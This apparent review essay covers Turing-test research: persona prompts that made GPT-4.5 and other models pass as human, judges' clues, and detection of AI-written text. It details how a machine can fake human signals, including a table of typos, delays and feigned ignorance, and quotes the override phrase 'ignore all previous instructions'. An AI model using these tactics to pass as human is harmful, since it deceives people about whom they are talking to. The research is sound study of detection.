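| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When given the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human over the real person significantly more often than chance, by both Prolific participants and students. The persona raised LLaMa's win rate by 18 percentage points. Prolific participants then picked LLaMa as the human more often than the real person, while students picked the two about equally often.

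Without the persona, judges on Prolific were not significantly better than chance against either GPT-4.5 or LLaMa. This is weak evidence that the two models passed there, because LLaMa's 47% win rate comes from only 70 games and its long-run rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 59%. The students were clearly better than chance against both models. In neither population did GPT-4.5 without the persona do significantly better than ELIZA. When the populations are pooled, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and ELIZA won 23%. Chance would not often produce a gap that large, but it is small given that ELIZA is about sixty years older.

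Every machine did worse against the students. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where people ate lunch on campus. But the students also tended to do better against ELIZA, which judges can unmask without local knowledge. When students and Prolific judges asked the same type of question, the students were right more often for all but one type. They may have been more attentive, or more used to this kind of chat.

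The participants' ages make the Prolific result more surprising. They averaged 39, compared with 21 for the students, so a 19-year-old who writes in internet slang was a less likely person to meet on Prolific. A judge who considered this should have found the character slightly suspicious there, but it won more often than it did among students. As with the Ukrainian schoolboy Eugene Goostman, judges seem to have considered whether the replies sounded like a real person of that kind, not how likely they were to meet one.

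### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To see whether more time would help judges, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with a fifteen-minute limit and no way to finish early. It had 205 participants from Prolific and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per chat. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed by the registered criterion, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only borderline statistically significant.

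It is unclear why GPT-5 fell short of GPT-4.5's 76% with Prolific judges, because the model and the chat length changed together. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they played in both formats. LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance, though both would be expected if more time helps judges a little.

If each of LLaMa's messages had misled the judge by the same amount, independently of the others, its win rate of 65% after four replies would have grown to about 73% after eleven, but it shrank. Either later messages gave the judges evidence that pointed to the right answer, or the persona's messages kept repeating the same few signals, which the judges had taken in after a minute or two. The second possibility fits another result from the same study, that judges who exchanged more messages within the fifteen-minute games were no more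 accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

In the five-minute games, longer chats went with higher accuracy against LLaMa but lower accuracy against ELIZA. The ELIZA result probably has more to do with which judges kept chatting than with time itself. Judges could stop whenever they liked, so those who recognised a crude program could decide at once, and more of the judges in the longer games would be unsure.

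### What judges asked and what they noticed

Jones and Bergen coded the messages and found that judges asked about the witness's day or personal details in 61% of the five-minute games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Judges asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and asked knowledge or reasoning questions of the kind Turing had imagined in only 12%. A five-word answer is a normal reply to "how's your day going", so the judges' questions made the persona's brevity look natural.

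The most accurate judges typed nonsense, hit random keys, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried these methods, and those who did may already have been more skilful. Judges who asked about the weather or human experiences were the least accurate. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from text full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind, so such descriptions are easy to imitate.

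In 2024, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, among the best results in that study. Those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time. In 2023, one of the most successful tactics was to write in a language other than English. Perhaps the questions that used to work no longer work on newer models. But the studies also used different formats and judges, and judges chose their own tactics.

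When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some chose a witness because of a typo or because one chat "went smoother". Many could say only that their choice felt right. Verdicts were most accurate when judges cited how a witness handled questions or what it did not know. One judge complained that a witness "always asks question back", and another chose a witness who lacked knowledge "that any AI should know".

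These two reasons suggest that a machine that evades by returning questions is easier to catch once the judge notices the habit. Some of that accuracy may come from games against ELIZA, which turns statements back into questions by design. The result for ignorance is harder to explain, because the persona was supposed to plead ignorance too. Jones and Bergen remark that a model has to guess which things most people don't know, and judges who looked for gaps in knowledge could evidently still use them to identify the real person.

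One judge who picked ELIZA over a real person wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA can't be rude on purpose, but it reflects messages back or urges the other person to go on, which in a casual chat can sound bored and mocking. GPT-4o, a far more capable program, was picked as the human about as often when it had no persona, but it made the opposite impression because it talked like an assistant.

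### How a machine can seem more human than a person

A perfect imitation of the human witnesses would win half its games, so a win rate of 73% needs another explanation. Jones and Bergen propose that a machine can match the judge's idea of a human better than many real people do.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any person behaving strangely. Suppose a judge scores each witness from 0 to 10 on how well the chat fits the idea of a person. Real people's scores spread evenly from 3 to 9. The machine is instructed to keep to one well-chosen manner and always scores 7.5, so it beats three people in four. Some of the people it beats are stiff or formal, and others write long, careful answers because they are taking the task seriously.

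If this is right, win rates should change as people's expectations of AI change. Judges who expect a machine to be polite and well informed will keep mistaking a model posing as a sullen teenager who knows nothing for a human. Once enough judges have met machines that write this way, the same persona could make them suspicious. Jones and Bergen also suggest a direct test: give the human witnesses the same persona and see whether judges pick them as human as often as they pick the model.

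Critics can still dismiss these results as a trick. Temtsin and colleagues compare the young, sassy character who is bad at maths, from the instructions for the earlier two-party test, to the character that helped Eugene Goostman. They suspect that both work by lowering the judge's expectations. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, follows instructions that people wrote, and that developers could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. In UC San Diego's article on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen describes a different weakness. He says the models can appear human but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take".

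The experiments suggest that both the persona and the model mattered. With the same persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and LLaMa in 56%, so the result depended partly on how well the model played the character. Without the persona, both models lost most of their games. Jones and Bergen's argument that style alone can't beat real people would be stronger if the human witnesses had been trying to show what they could do.

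There is some reason to doubt that the human witnesses were making an effort. Participants received course credit or a fee, with no prize for convincing a judge, and each had to be the human witness four times. They wrote enough to beat ELIZA, which ignores what people say, and GPT-4o, which sounds like a help desk, but those results don't show that the witnesses were trying. Rahimov and colleagues did pay human witnesses a bonus when the judge was right, but they tested only a tiny model.

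More skilled judges might also have done better. Jones and Bergen found that no characteristic they measured, including age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use, predicted accuracy in both populations, but they did not recruit experts. They would also have had difficulty detecting modest differences in skill, because each participant judged only four games, against four different machines. A person who would be right 70% of the time in the long run will get two or fewer out of four about a third of the time.

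In the 2023 test, people with some knowledge of language models did better than people with none, but there was no such benefit in the preregistered 2024 test. One visitor to the public version of the three-party game reported finding the human in two questions by asking how many words the question contained. The machine gave the wrong number and stuck to it, while the person gave the right one and seemed annoyed at having to confirm it. One success proves little, but it is an example of how a judge can use the five minutes to test a known weakness of language models instead of making small talk.

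### Tests in which judges caught the machine

Two other three-party experiments had the opposite result. In one, Restrepo Echavarría ran ten seven-minute games with ChatGPT-4, and judges found the human in nine. The judges said they recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person did. Temtsin and colleagues report that he put the chance of ChatGPT-4 passing at 0.98%, but that figure is actually the probability that judges guessing at random would be right in exactly nine of ten games. With so few games, the judges' long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, also objects that such limited data can't justify concluding that the model fails. He adds that a 50% mark is not the only reasonable criterion, and that one could instead measure how close the machine comes to a human's result.

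Temtsin and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their judges caught GPT-4-Turbo in all but one of 37 games. The judge and the human witness sat in different rooms, with a separate laptop for each chat and no time limit. At the end, the judge stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. Participants practised with the software beforehand, and an experimenter watched over a video link so that nobody did anything else during the game. Jones and Bergen could not control this online, where a phone call might distract a witness.

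Temtsin and colleagues suspect that machines succeeded in earlier tests because of time limits. Their games against GPT-4-Turbo lasted 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12, and only four games in the whole study ended within five minutes. They found no significant link between a game's length and the judge's accuracy. However, judges were wrong about the machine only once, so accuracy hardly varied and any link with length would have been hard to detect.

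Time can't be the main reason for the difference, though. Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted 15 minutes, more than the typical game in New Zealand, yet judges were right only 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa. Judges in an unlimited game can continue until they are satisfied, but that advantage is unlikely to raise accuracy from 41% to 97%.

The prompts differ much more. Temtsin and colleagues told the model to use formal language with grammatical errors, answer questions strictly and seldom ask one back. These instructions describe a careful writer with imperfect grammar, while Jones and Bergen's prompt describes someone who makes little effort. Without the persona, Jones and Bergen's results are closer to those from New Zealand, since judges identified the human 79% of the time when the other witness was GPT-4o. Much of the remaining gap may come from the older model,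 more careful judges and more committed human witnesses.

The New Zealand result is good evidence that people can identify a capable model with a poorly chosen manner when they have time and pay attention. It does not contradict the finding that GPT-4.5 with a persona fooled hurried judges online, and Temtsin and colleagues go beyond their data when they call all claims of a pass premature. Neither team has tested one model with both prompts in both settings, which would show how much the model's manner and the test conditions each affect the result.

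GPT-5 is the newest model for which Jones and Bergen have a win rate. Zhao and colleagues also tested it, but their 1,920 participants each gave a single verdict on written answers to set questions. Judges in that design can't follow up on a vague reply, and evasive answers don't help a model.

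## Which clues judges use and which mislead them

In a live chat, judges can follow up on a vague reply, but they still have to decide which features of the answers to trust. A clue, such as a typo or a story about a bad boss, helps them only if people and machines produce it at different rates and the judge knows which of them produces it more often. It must also be hard to fake, because otherwise anyone can remove the difference by rewriting the machine's instructions.

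A typo or a reply like "idk lol" is evidence of a human only to the extent that people send it more often than the bot does. A persona prompt can shrink or reverse that difference without the judge knowing.

Judges now mostly take the clues in this table as signs of a person.

| Clue | What a machine needs to fake it |
|---|---|
| Typos, slang, missing full stops | A line in its prompt, and enough restraint not to overdo it |
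| A slow reply | A timer |
| A personal story the judge can't check | Nothing beyond its ordinary training |
| Not knowing things | An instruction to plead ignorance, and a good guess at what most people don't know |
| Remembering something the judge and the human witness both lived through | Facts that it usually has no way to get |

Judges can learn more from the presence of some of these clues than from their absence. A full paragraph that arrives within a second comes from a machine or from someone pasting text, but a slow reply is weak evidence of a person because software can be programmed to delay its replies. A witness who explains tax law in three languages is probably a machine, but one who answers "no idea" could be a person or a machine.

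### The Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finland and linked each judgement to the reason the judge gave. They expected the machine to fail because language models learn from far less Finnish than English. Everyday spoken Finnish also differs markedly from formal Finnish, so the text that models learn from may not show how Finns chat.

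The researchers recruited participants through Tampere University, and 36 people finished the game in May 2026. Each was judge and witness at the same time, on one screen. When a judge typed a question, the software sent it to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. Both answers appeared together, so reply speed could not be a clue. The judge picked the answer they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote down a reason. Judges had to ask at least three questions and had no time limit. They asked a median of five questions, games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and the 36 games produced 178 judged exchanges.

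Segersven and Henttonen got their persona by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who wants to come across as an ordinary person, not an intelligent or helpful one. This character writes briefly, uses everyday expressions and unfinished sentences, and may forget details, be sarcastic or answer evasively. It closely resembles Jones and Bergen's low-effort character, perhaps because the model had learnt from accounts of earlier tests.

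The researchers added one instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's answer to the same question, so length could no longer give the model away. But the instruction also gave the model useful information about its human competitor, since a lazy human answer now led to an equally short one from the model. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model.

They scored the judges with the identification ratio, a measure from sociology:

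identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

The ratio is the number of right judgements minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. It is 1 if every judgement is right, −1 if every judgement is wrong, and about 0 if judges are guessing. A judgement counts as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio is 1/36, or 0.03. Only 47% of the final verdicts were right, but that is not worse than chance, because the undecided judges lower the percentage. If those three had guessed, accuracy would have been about 51%, which is (1 + ratio)/2. Over the 178 single exchanges, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, a ratio of −0.02.

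The model passed by the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had registered, because the judges' final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance. That criterion is lenient with only 36 games. The judges' long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, and a test of this size would miss a true accuracy of two-thirds about half the time. The study also did not include a weak program like ELIZA as a check that the judges were trying.

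### Language style and other reasons

The judges' reasons are more informative than their overall score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 exchanges by the main reason the judge gave.

| What the judge went by | Exchanges | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language style, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
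| Technical probing of what language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Bodily and sensory experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges relied on language style in 58 exchanges and were wrong far more often than right. Half the judges started with this approach, and 30 of the 36 used it at least once. The remaining exchanges contain about 16 more correct judgements than incorrect ones, a ratio of about 0.13. The judges had some ability to recognise the machine, but their misreading of its style cancelled it out.

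The positive figures are less certain. The researchers compared each approach with all the other exchanges, so judgements about a personal self look better partly because language style did so badly. On its own, a ratio of 0.14 over 73 exchanges could be due to chance. Technical probing had the highest ratio, but its difference from the other exchanges was just short of significance (p = 0.059). The researchers call it a trend in the text but label it significant in one table. The categories are also blurry, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 39% of the exchanges and settled those by discussion.

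In one exchange, a judge mistook the model for the human because of a missing comma and the word "mee", a colloquial form that the researchers translate as "gonna". The judge had asked what tips the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The model advised worrying less about what others think, added that not everything works out straight away, and recommended doing what you like even if it is a bit embarrassing. The human would have started exercising earlier, saw no rush to choose a career, and would have bought Bitcoin on turning 18.

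The model left out a comma and wrote "mee" because its prompt asked for everyday language and imperfect writing. The person, who had no such instructions, followed Finnish comma rules. The content might have been a better guide, since the model's advice would suit almost anyone and the person's Bitcoin joke was more specific. But models can make jokes too, so the joke would have been only a weak clue.

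Sixteen judges cited colloquial language as a reason in 23 exchanges, always as a sign of a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. Colloquial language distinguished the two witnesses in these exchanges, so a judge who took it as a sign of a chatbot would have done very well. The alignment index of Zhao and colleagues measures this kind of backwards reading.

The same rule works when the impostor is a person. Sociologists have used this kind of game for two decades to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, and Segersven and Henttonen report that language style was consistently the judges' most accurate guide. Even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. People need years among native speakers to pick up a way of talking, which makes it hard for an outsider to fake, but a language model can imitate it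 on request.

Judges who had asked about personal matters or bodily experience at least once were less confident in their final verdicts. Perhaps a clue such as a missing comma feels more conclusive than what someone says about their memories. People also relied on style in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where they tried to tell AI-written group discussions from human ones, and 82.5% of their explanations mentioned a feature of style.

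### What a machine hasn't lived through

Shared experience may be harder to fake than style. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a pilot in which rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4 posing as a climber. It passed in several areas of climbing talk but failed on bodily experience. Segersven and Mannila (2025), in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, report that it was convincing on jargon and facts, but not when discussing fear or the discipline of training.

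In the Finnish test, judgements based on bodily experience were right as often as they were wrong. Only 14 exchanges fall into that category, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also used ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model than the ChatGPT-4 in the climbing study. The judges' knowledge may also matter. A climber knows in detail what fear on a rock face is like and can notice when an answer gets it slightly wrong, but a judge who asks a stranger about the weather has little to check the answer against. In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, judges who asked about the weather were among the least accurate.

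Segersven and Mannila also give an example in which style was a good clue. The judge, a programmer, asked two witnesses what they do when they get stuck on a task. The model listed steps, from checking the error messages to asking colleagues. The person said it depended on the problem, and that they would ask a colleague they thought knew the topic. The judge correctly picked the person, partly because the other answer was "very list-like". The Finnish prompt ruled out lists and textbook structure, so the same clue would not have worked there.

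A program with enough information about a person can fool even people who know that person well. Schumacher and colleagues, who ran the DoppelBot game with middle-school pupils, cite work by Shi and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained on specific people's data imitated them. Close friends and family failed to identify the AI 44% of the time.

### Typos in declared and hidden chatbots

Experiments that vary a single clue can show whether it has an effect of its own. Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, had a researcher play a chatbot that answered set questions, and varied whether the answers contained typos and words in capital letters. Typos made the chatbot seem less human, so these first results contradict what happened in the games.

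Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, also found that typing errors can make a chatbot seem less human. They studied 228 people who each booked an electric bike through a chatbot, and randomly gave each person one of four versions. Two were plain, and two were made more human-like with a name, emoticons and a short delay before replying. One version of each kind made typing errors modelled on people's, such as "Heloo". Errors lowered the human-like bot's perceived humanness score from 6.50 to 5.76 and the plain bot's from 4.33 to 3.85, though the plain bot's drop could be due to chance.

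Part of this drop may come from how Bührke and colleagues measured humanness. Only one of their five questions asked whether the bot seemed human-like. The others asked about qualities such as competence and conscientiousness, and a spelling mistake would lower those ratings for a person too.

The bots in these experiments were also openly bots. The human-like one introduced itself as Laura and said it was not a human being. A typo could not make a customer think it was human, but it could show that someone had built the bot carelessly. Participants blamed the developer, and one called the errors "a sign of unprofessionalism". In a game where the judge doesn't know whether a bot is typing, a typo can count as evidence of a person.

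Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, tested this explanation. They showed 386 people the opening messages of a customer service agent, who in half the cases typed "esle" and then corrected it to "else". They told some participants that the agent was a chatbot, told others that it was a human employee, and told the rest neither. The table gives the average humanness score on a scale from 1 to 7.

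| What participants knew about the agent | No typo | Corrected typo |
|---|---|---|
| It was a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 |
| It was a human employee | 3.78 | 5.30 |
| Neither | 3.14 | 4.97 |

The corrected typo raised the score in every case, and by more than twice as much when the agent's identity was unknown as when it was a known chatbot. This fits the idea that a typo has more effect when people are still unsure who they are talking to.

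It doesn't fully resolve the conflict with the games, because uncorrected typos made no difference. In another of Bluvstein and colleagues' experiments, 518 people chatted with an agent of unknown identity. The agent scored 3.45 with no typos, 3.50 with two uncorrected typos and 4.07 when it corrected them. Bluvstein and colleagues think a correction suggests someone who pays attention and cares how they come across. Readers may also have overlooked the uncorrected typos. Afterwards, 66 of the 173 people who saw them couldn't say which typo the agent had made, compared with 23 of the 156 who saw corrected ones.

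Most bots in the games had instructions to make mistakes but none to correct them. If uncorrected typos make bots seem human there, the setting may be the reason. People expect careful spelling from a company but not from a stranger in a chat game, and players in 2023 expected machines to spell perfectly. Corrected typos are no harder to fake than uncorrected ones, and a simple script produced the corrected typos in the experiment with 518 people.

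*Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the researchers who ran the bike-rental experiment, found in two experiments that the more human an agent seems, the more normal its minor errors look and the less people search for a cause. An error may therefore do less harm to a bot that already seems human than to one under suspicion.

### Reply speed

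Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018), in *Faster is Not Always Better*, compared a customer service chatbot that answered almost instantly with one that waited longer when the customer's message or its own reply was more complex. The delay made the chatbot seem more human and left customers more satisfied.

In their next experiment, the effect of a delayed reply depended on whether people had used chatbots before. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, told 202 people that they would be talking to a chatbot, which replied either at once or after 2.3 seconds on average. They measured social presence, the feeling of human contact, from 1 to 7. The delay raised the score from 3.12 to 3.80 among people who had never used a chatbot, but lowered it from 4.25 to 3.74 among experienced users. Novices seem to have compared the bot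 with friends on a messaging app, while experienced users compared it with other bots. Neither group had to decide whether they were talking to a bot, so these scores don't show how often a delay would make a hidden bot pass as human.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work on a task by text chat in groups of three. In many groups, one or both of the other members were undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought each teammate was human or AI, or that they were unsure. They identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones. That gives a d′ of 0.12, which is not statistically different from zero. Participants were no better or worse at identifying agents designed to be contrarian than supportive ones.

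Participants were less likely to call slow teammates AI, with about 19% lower odds when a teammate's average reply time was one standard deviation longer. Words such as "fast", "quick" and "script" were typical of comments on teammates they took for AI. But all the measured clues together barely predicted the verdicts, which suggests that participants had no consistent method. A computer model could classify the teammates accurately from their behaviour, so the conversations did contain enough information to tell humans from AI. Participants had been working on a task, not looking for bots, so they had no reason to ask the questions a judge would ask.

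### Rules of thumb for AI-written text

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022; final version 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read profiles of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites, some written by people and the rest by language models. In the three main experiments, readers correctly identified the source 50% to 52% of the time. Their verdicts still agreed with one another more than chance would produce, because they shared faulty rules of thumb rather than simply guessing.

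To find these rules, the researchers compared the features that made readers say "AI" with the features that AI-written profiles really had more often.

| Feature of the profile | Effect on the odds that readers called it AI | Effect on the odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | up 10.5% | up 23% |
| Repetition | up 8% | up 47% |
| Grammar problems | up 5% | down 15% |
| Long words, rare word pairs | up | down |
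| Family topics, "I" and "my" | down | no clear effect |

Readers correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI but gave them too little weight. They took grammar problems and long words as evidence for the wrong source, and gave some weight to family topics, which did not help identify the source. A simple rule of labeling a profile as AI if at least one in three raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers asked directly about the source.

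Jakesch and colleagues then trained programs to predict which profiles readers would think were human, and used them to select AI-written profiles likely to pass. Readers called the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, but called profiles by real people human only 51.7% of the time. This did not require a more capable language model. Someone writing a persona prompt does something similar by hand when they work out what judges expect of a person and write it into the instructions.

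Judges in these experiments treated grammar mistakes as a weak sign of AI. Players of "Human or Not?" in 2023 instead took typos as a sign of a person, probably because people's experience of machines had shifted from clumsy programs to ChatGPT.

### Whether practice helps

Jakesch and colleagues also tried paying readers for correct answers and telling them after each profile whether they were right. Accuracy stayed at 51.6% with payment and 51.2% with feedback. The profiles were short, and the two clues that worked would have raised accuracy to only about 59%, so readers had little to learn.

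Other researchers have had more success with feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and chose which one a person had written. Those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. Many began with false ideas about how stiff or readable AI text would be. Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident.

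Some people also learn to recognize AI-generated text through work. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) began with a pilot of five readers, in which only the one who edited AI-generated text every day was highly accurate. The researchers then recruited more people with similar backgrounds, who also proved accurate. Because they were looking for the upper limit of human ability, they kept only readers who met a performance requirement. The study therefore shows how accurate some experienced readers are, but not that heavy use would make anyone as accurate.

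Exposure to AI text alone doesn't seem to teach people to detect it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a study by Chein and colleagues (2024) in which fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, was the only measured trait or habit that strongly predicted how well people detected AI text. Seeing more mixed human and AI writing online did not help, and may even have made AI text seem more human. Yan and colleagues likewise found no reliable link between participants' knowledge of AI and their accuracy.

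These results are consistent with each other if people learn only when they find out who wrote each text. The Czech readers learned the answer each time, and someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts knows where they came from. Someone scrolling through social media rarely finds out, so they can keep using a wrong rule no matter how many examples they see. At the end of each game, DoppelBot's pupils saw which players had been bots, and their accuracy improved over two days.

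But judges can also learn clues that stop working when the machine's instructions change. In the Finnish test, 83% of the people who registered used language models at least monthly. They would have seen many tidy, formal answers and few in the spoken Finnish that the test model used. That experience may have convinced them that only a person would write "mee".

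## Outside readers and language models as judges

Someone who reads a chat afterwards sees the same words as the judge who took part in it, but can't choose the questions or follow up on a vague answer. People are in this position whenever they read an exchange between strangers online. Researchers have also asked language models who wrote a finished text, and some have let the models question the witnesses themselves. If any of these judges can tell a bot from a person, the text contains enough information to do so, and the judges who failed must have missed or misread it.

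### Reading someone else's chat

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had taken no part in a Turing test read its transcripts. The human readers and both models were less accurate than the live judges, and overall they were right less than half the time.

A score below 50% doesn't prove that a judge mistook signs of a human for signs of a machine and vice versa. Each verdict concerned a single witness, so a judge who tended to answer "human" would also score below 50% if most of the witnesses were machines.

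However, the readers and the two models called the best-performing GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real people. A general tendency to answer "human" would raise the rates for both the witness and real people, so it can't explain the difference.

One likely reason is that the "best" witness was the most successful of several, and its prompt kept it close to what readers expect of a stranger online. Readers also can't challenge evasive replies. If a witness answers a question with "why do you ask?", a live judge can insist on an answer, but a reader sees only what the live judge did next, which was often to move on to more small talk.

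*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with outside readers, which collected 72,191 verdicts from 1,916 people and 10 AI judges. It covered six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and colour naming. According to *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a manuscript of the same study, 190 people and nine AI models produced 510 chats of up to 24 messages for the conversation task. Each chat was between two people, two machines or one of each. The people chatting did not know whether their partner was a machine and were not trying to find out. Other people then read the chats and judged who was human.

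These readers recognised 66% of the people and 47% of the machines (d′ about 0.34). They did better when a chat contained one of each, recognising 68% of the people and 56% of the machines (d′ about 0.6). When both speakers were of the same kind, they called 64% of the people and 57% of the machines human (d′ only about 0.2). A mixed chat lets a reader compare a person with a machine, which is also the advantage of a three-party test.

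Little else helped the readers. Chats of 48 messages gave much the same results as chats of 24. Telling readers that half the responses came from people made no significant difference, and practice with feedback improved their results only slightly, possibly by chance. Thirty-three AI experts were better than other readers at recognising machines but no better at recognising people.

Live judges did far better in a follow-up test. Zhang and colleagues built a phone app that let a judge question a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time. The judges were right every time, even when the researchers asked the human witness to imitate a machine. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed itself by refusing a question and saying it was an AI, and the researchers could not fully hide differences in reply length and speed. When they repeated the test using Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled, the 28 participants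 made some mistakes, but they did better the more messages they exchanged.

The live judges' success can't be credited to questioning alone, because they also compared two witnesses side by side and faced an easy opponent in GPT-3.5. Jones and Bergen's live judges could also question and compare two witnesses, but they usually chose the wrong one when the opponent was GPT-4.5 with a persona.

### What a simple program found in one sentence

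Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples. It received one sentence at a time, as a list of numbers representing the sentence's meaning and wording. It correctly identified 65% of the people's sentences and 67% of the machines', a d′ of about 0.8. Human readers who saw the whole chat had a d′ less than half as high.

Blenderbot, an older chatbot, was the hardest model for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. When two Blenderbots talked to each other, readers called them human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did people chatting with each other. Blenderbot's sentences evidently had a recognisable pattern that readers either didn't notice or took as a sign of a person.

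The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on sentences from the same machines it was tested on. When the researchers tested it on a machine they had left out of the training, it did slightly worse than people. Such a classifier can show that the text of known bots differs from people's, but it may not detect a bot it wasn't trained on.

ChatGPT judged the same chats without special training. It did poorly when the researchers only asked it who was who. After they showed it one chat with the correct labels, it recognised 59% of the people and 56% of the machines, about as well as the human readers did. Almost all of its skill was in chats between a person and a machine, and it was close to guessing when both speakers were of the same kind.

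### Pairs of answers about short stories

Zhao and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the information in a text (encoding) from what a judge extracts (readout). The texts were answers to Strange Stories, a psychological test that asks people to explain what a character is thinking. They kept only correct answers, so that a judge couldn't spot the machine by its mistakes, and paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story. This gave 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5.

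Each of 3,824 people read one story with its two answers. Half had to pick the human answer and half the AI answer, and all of them rated their confidence and explained their choice in writing. The model that wrote the AI answers judged the same pairs under the same instructions.

In the table, d′ measures how well judges distinguished the two answers in each pair. Accuracy is roughly the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′/2, so the values are about 1.4 times as large as d′ for single witnesses. The alignment index runs from −1, for a judge who takes every clue to mean the opposite of what it does, to 1.

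| Writer | Judge | Asked to find | d′ | Approximate accuracy | Alignment index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | the AI answer | 1.36 | 75% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | People | the human answer | 1.10 | 70% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the AI answer | 0.79 | 65% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the human answer | −1.11 | 30% | −0.76 |
| GPT-5 | People | the AI answer | 0.77 | 65% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | People | the human answer | 0.27 | 55% | 0.35 |
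| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | the AI answer | 2.09 | 85–90% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | the human answer | 2.01 | 85–90% | 0.92 |

GPT-5's scores are close to the highest the method allows. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair from eight verdicts and adjusted perfect scores downwards, so even a judge who was always right would get only about 2.6.

To measure encoding, they scored every answer on twelve features, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and emotional words. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict from these features which answer in a pair was the human one. It was right 98.3% of the time when the other answer came from GPT-4 and 92.5% when it came from GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to people's, but a judge who weighed the twelve features correctly could still have picked the human answer more than 90% of the time.

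People did much worse than that. If they had used their clues consistently and only weighted them wrongly, they would have been right about 81% of the time at an alignment index of 0.62 and about 69% at 0.35. They were actually right about 65% and 55% of the time. Much of the loss must therefore have had other causes, such as inattention or different people using the same clue in opposite ways. The index describes the crowd's average weights, and each person judged only once, so it can't show whether any individual had a consistent method.

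The human judges still gave substantial weight to length, which had been the best clue to GPT-4 but no longer separated GPT-5's answers from people's. They made little use of punctuation and typos, which did separate them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learnt how older models wrote and had not updated their expectations. In support of this, participants who often used chatbots no longer relied on length when looking for the AI answer, and they did better. But they did no better than other participants when looking for the human answer.

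The two instructions are logically the same task, because finding one answer in a pair identifies the other. Yet people were clearly better at finding GPT-5's answer than at finding the person's. Perhaps the word "AI" made them look for a machine's habits, such as dense punctuation, while "human" made them look for signs of personality, which GPT-5's answers also showed. Three-party Turing tests ask judges to pick the human, so they may use the harder question. Nobody appears to have tried both questions in a live game.

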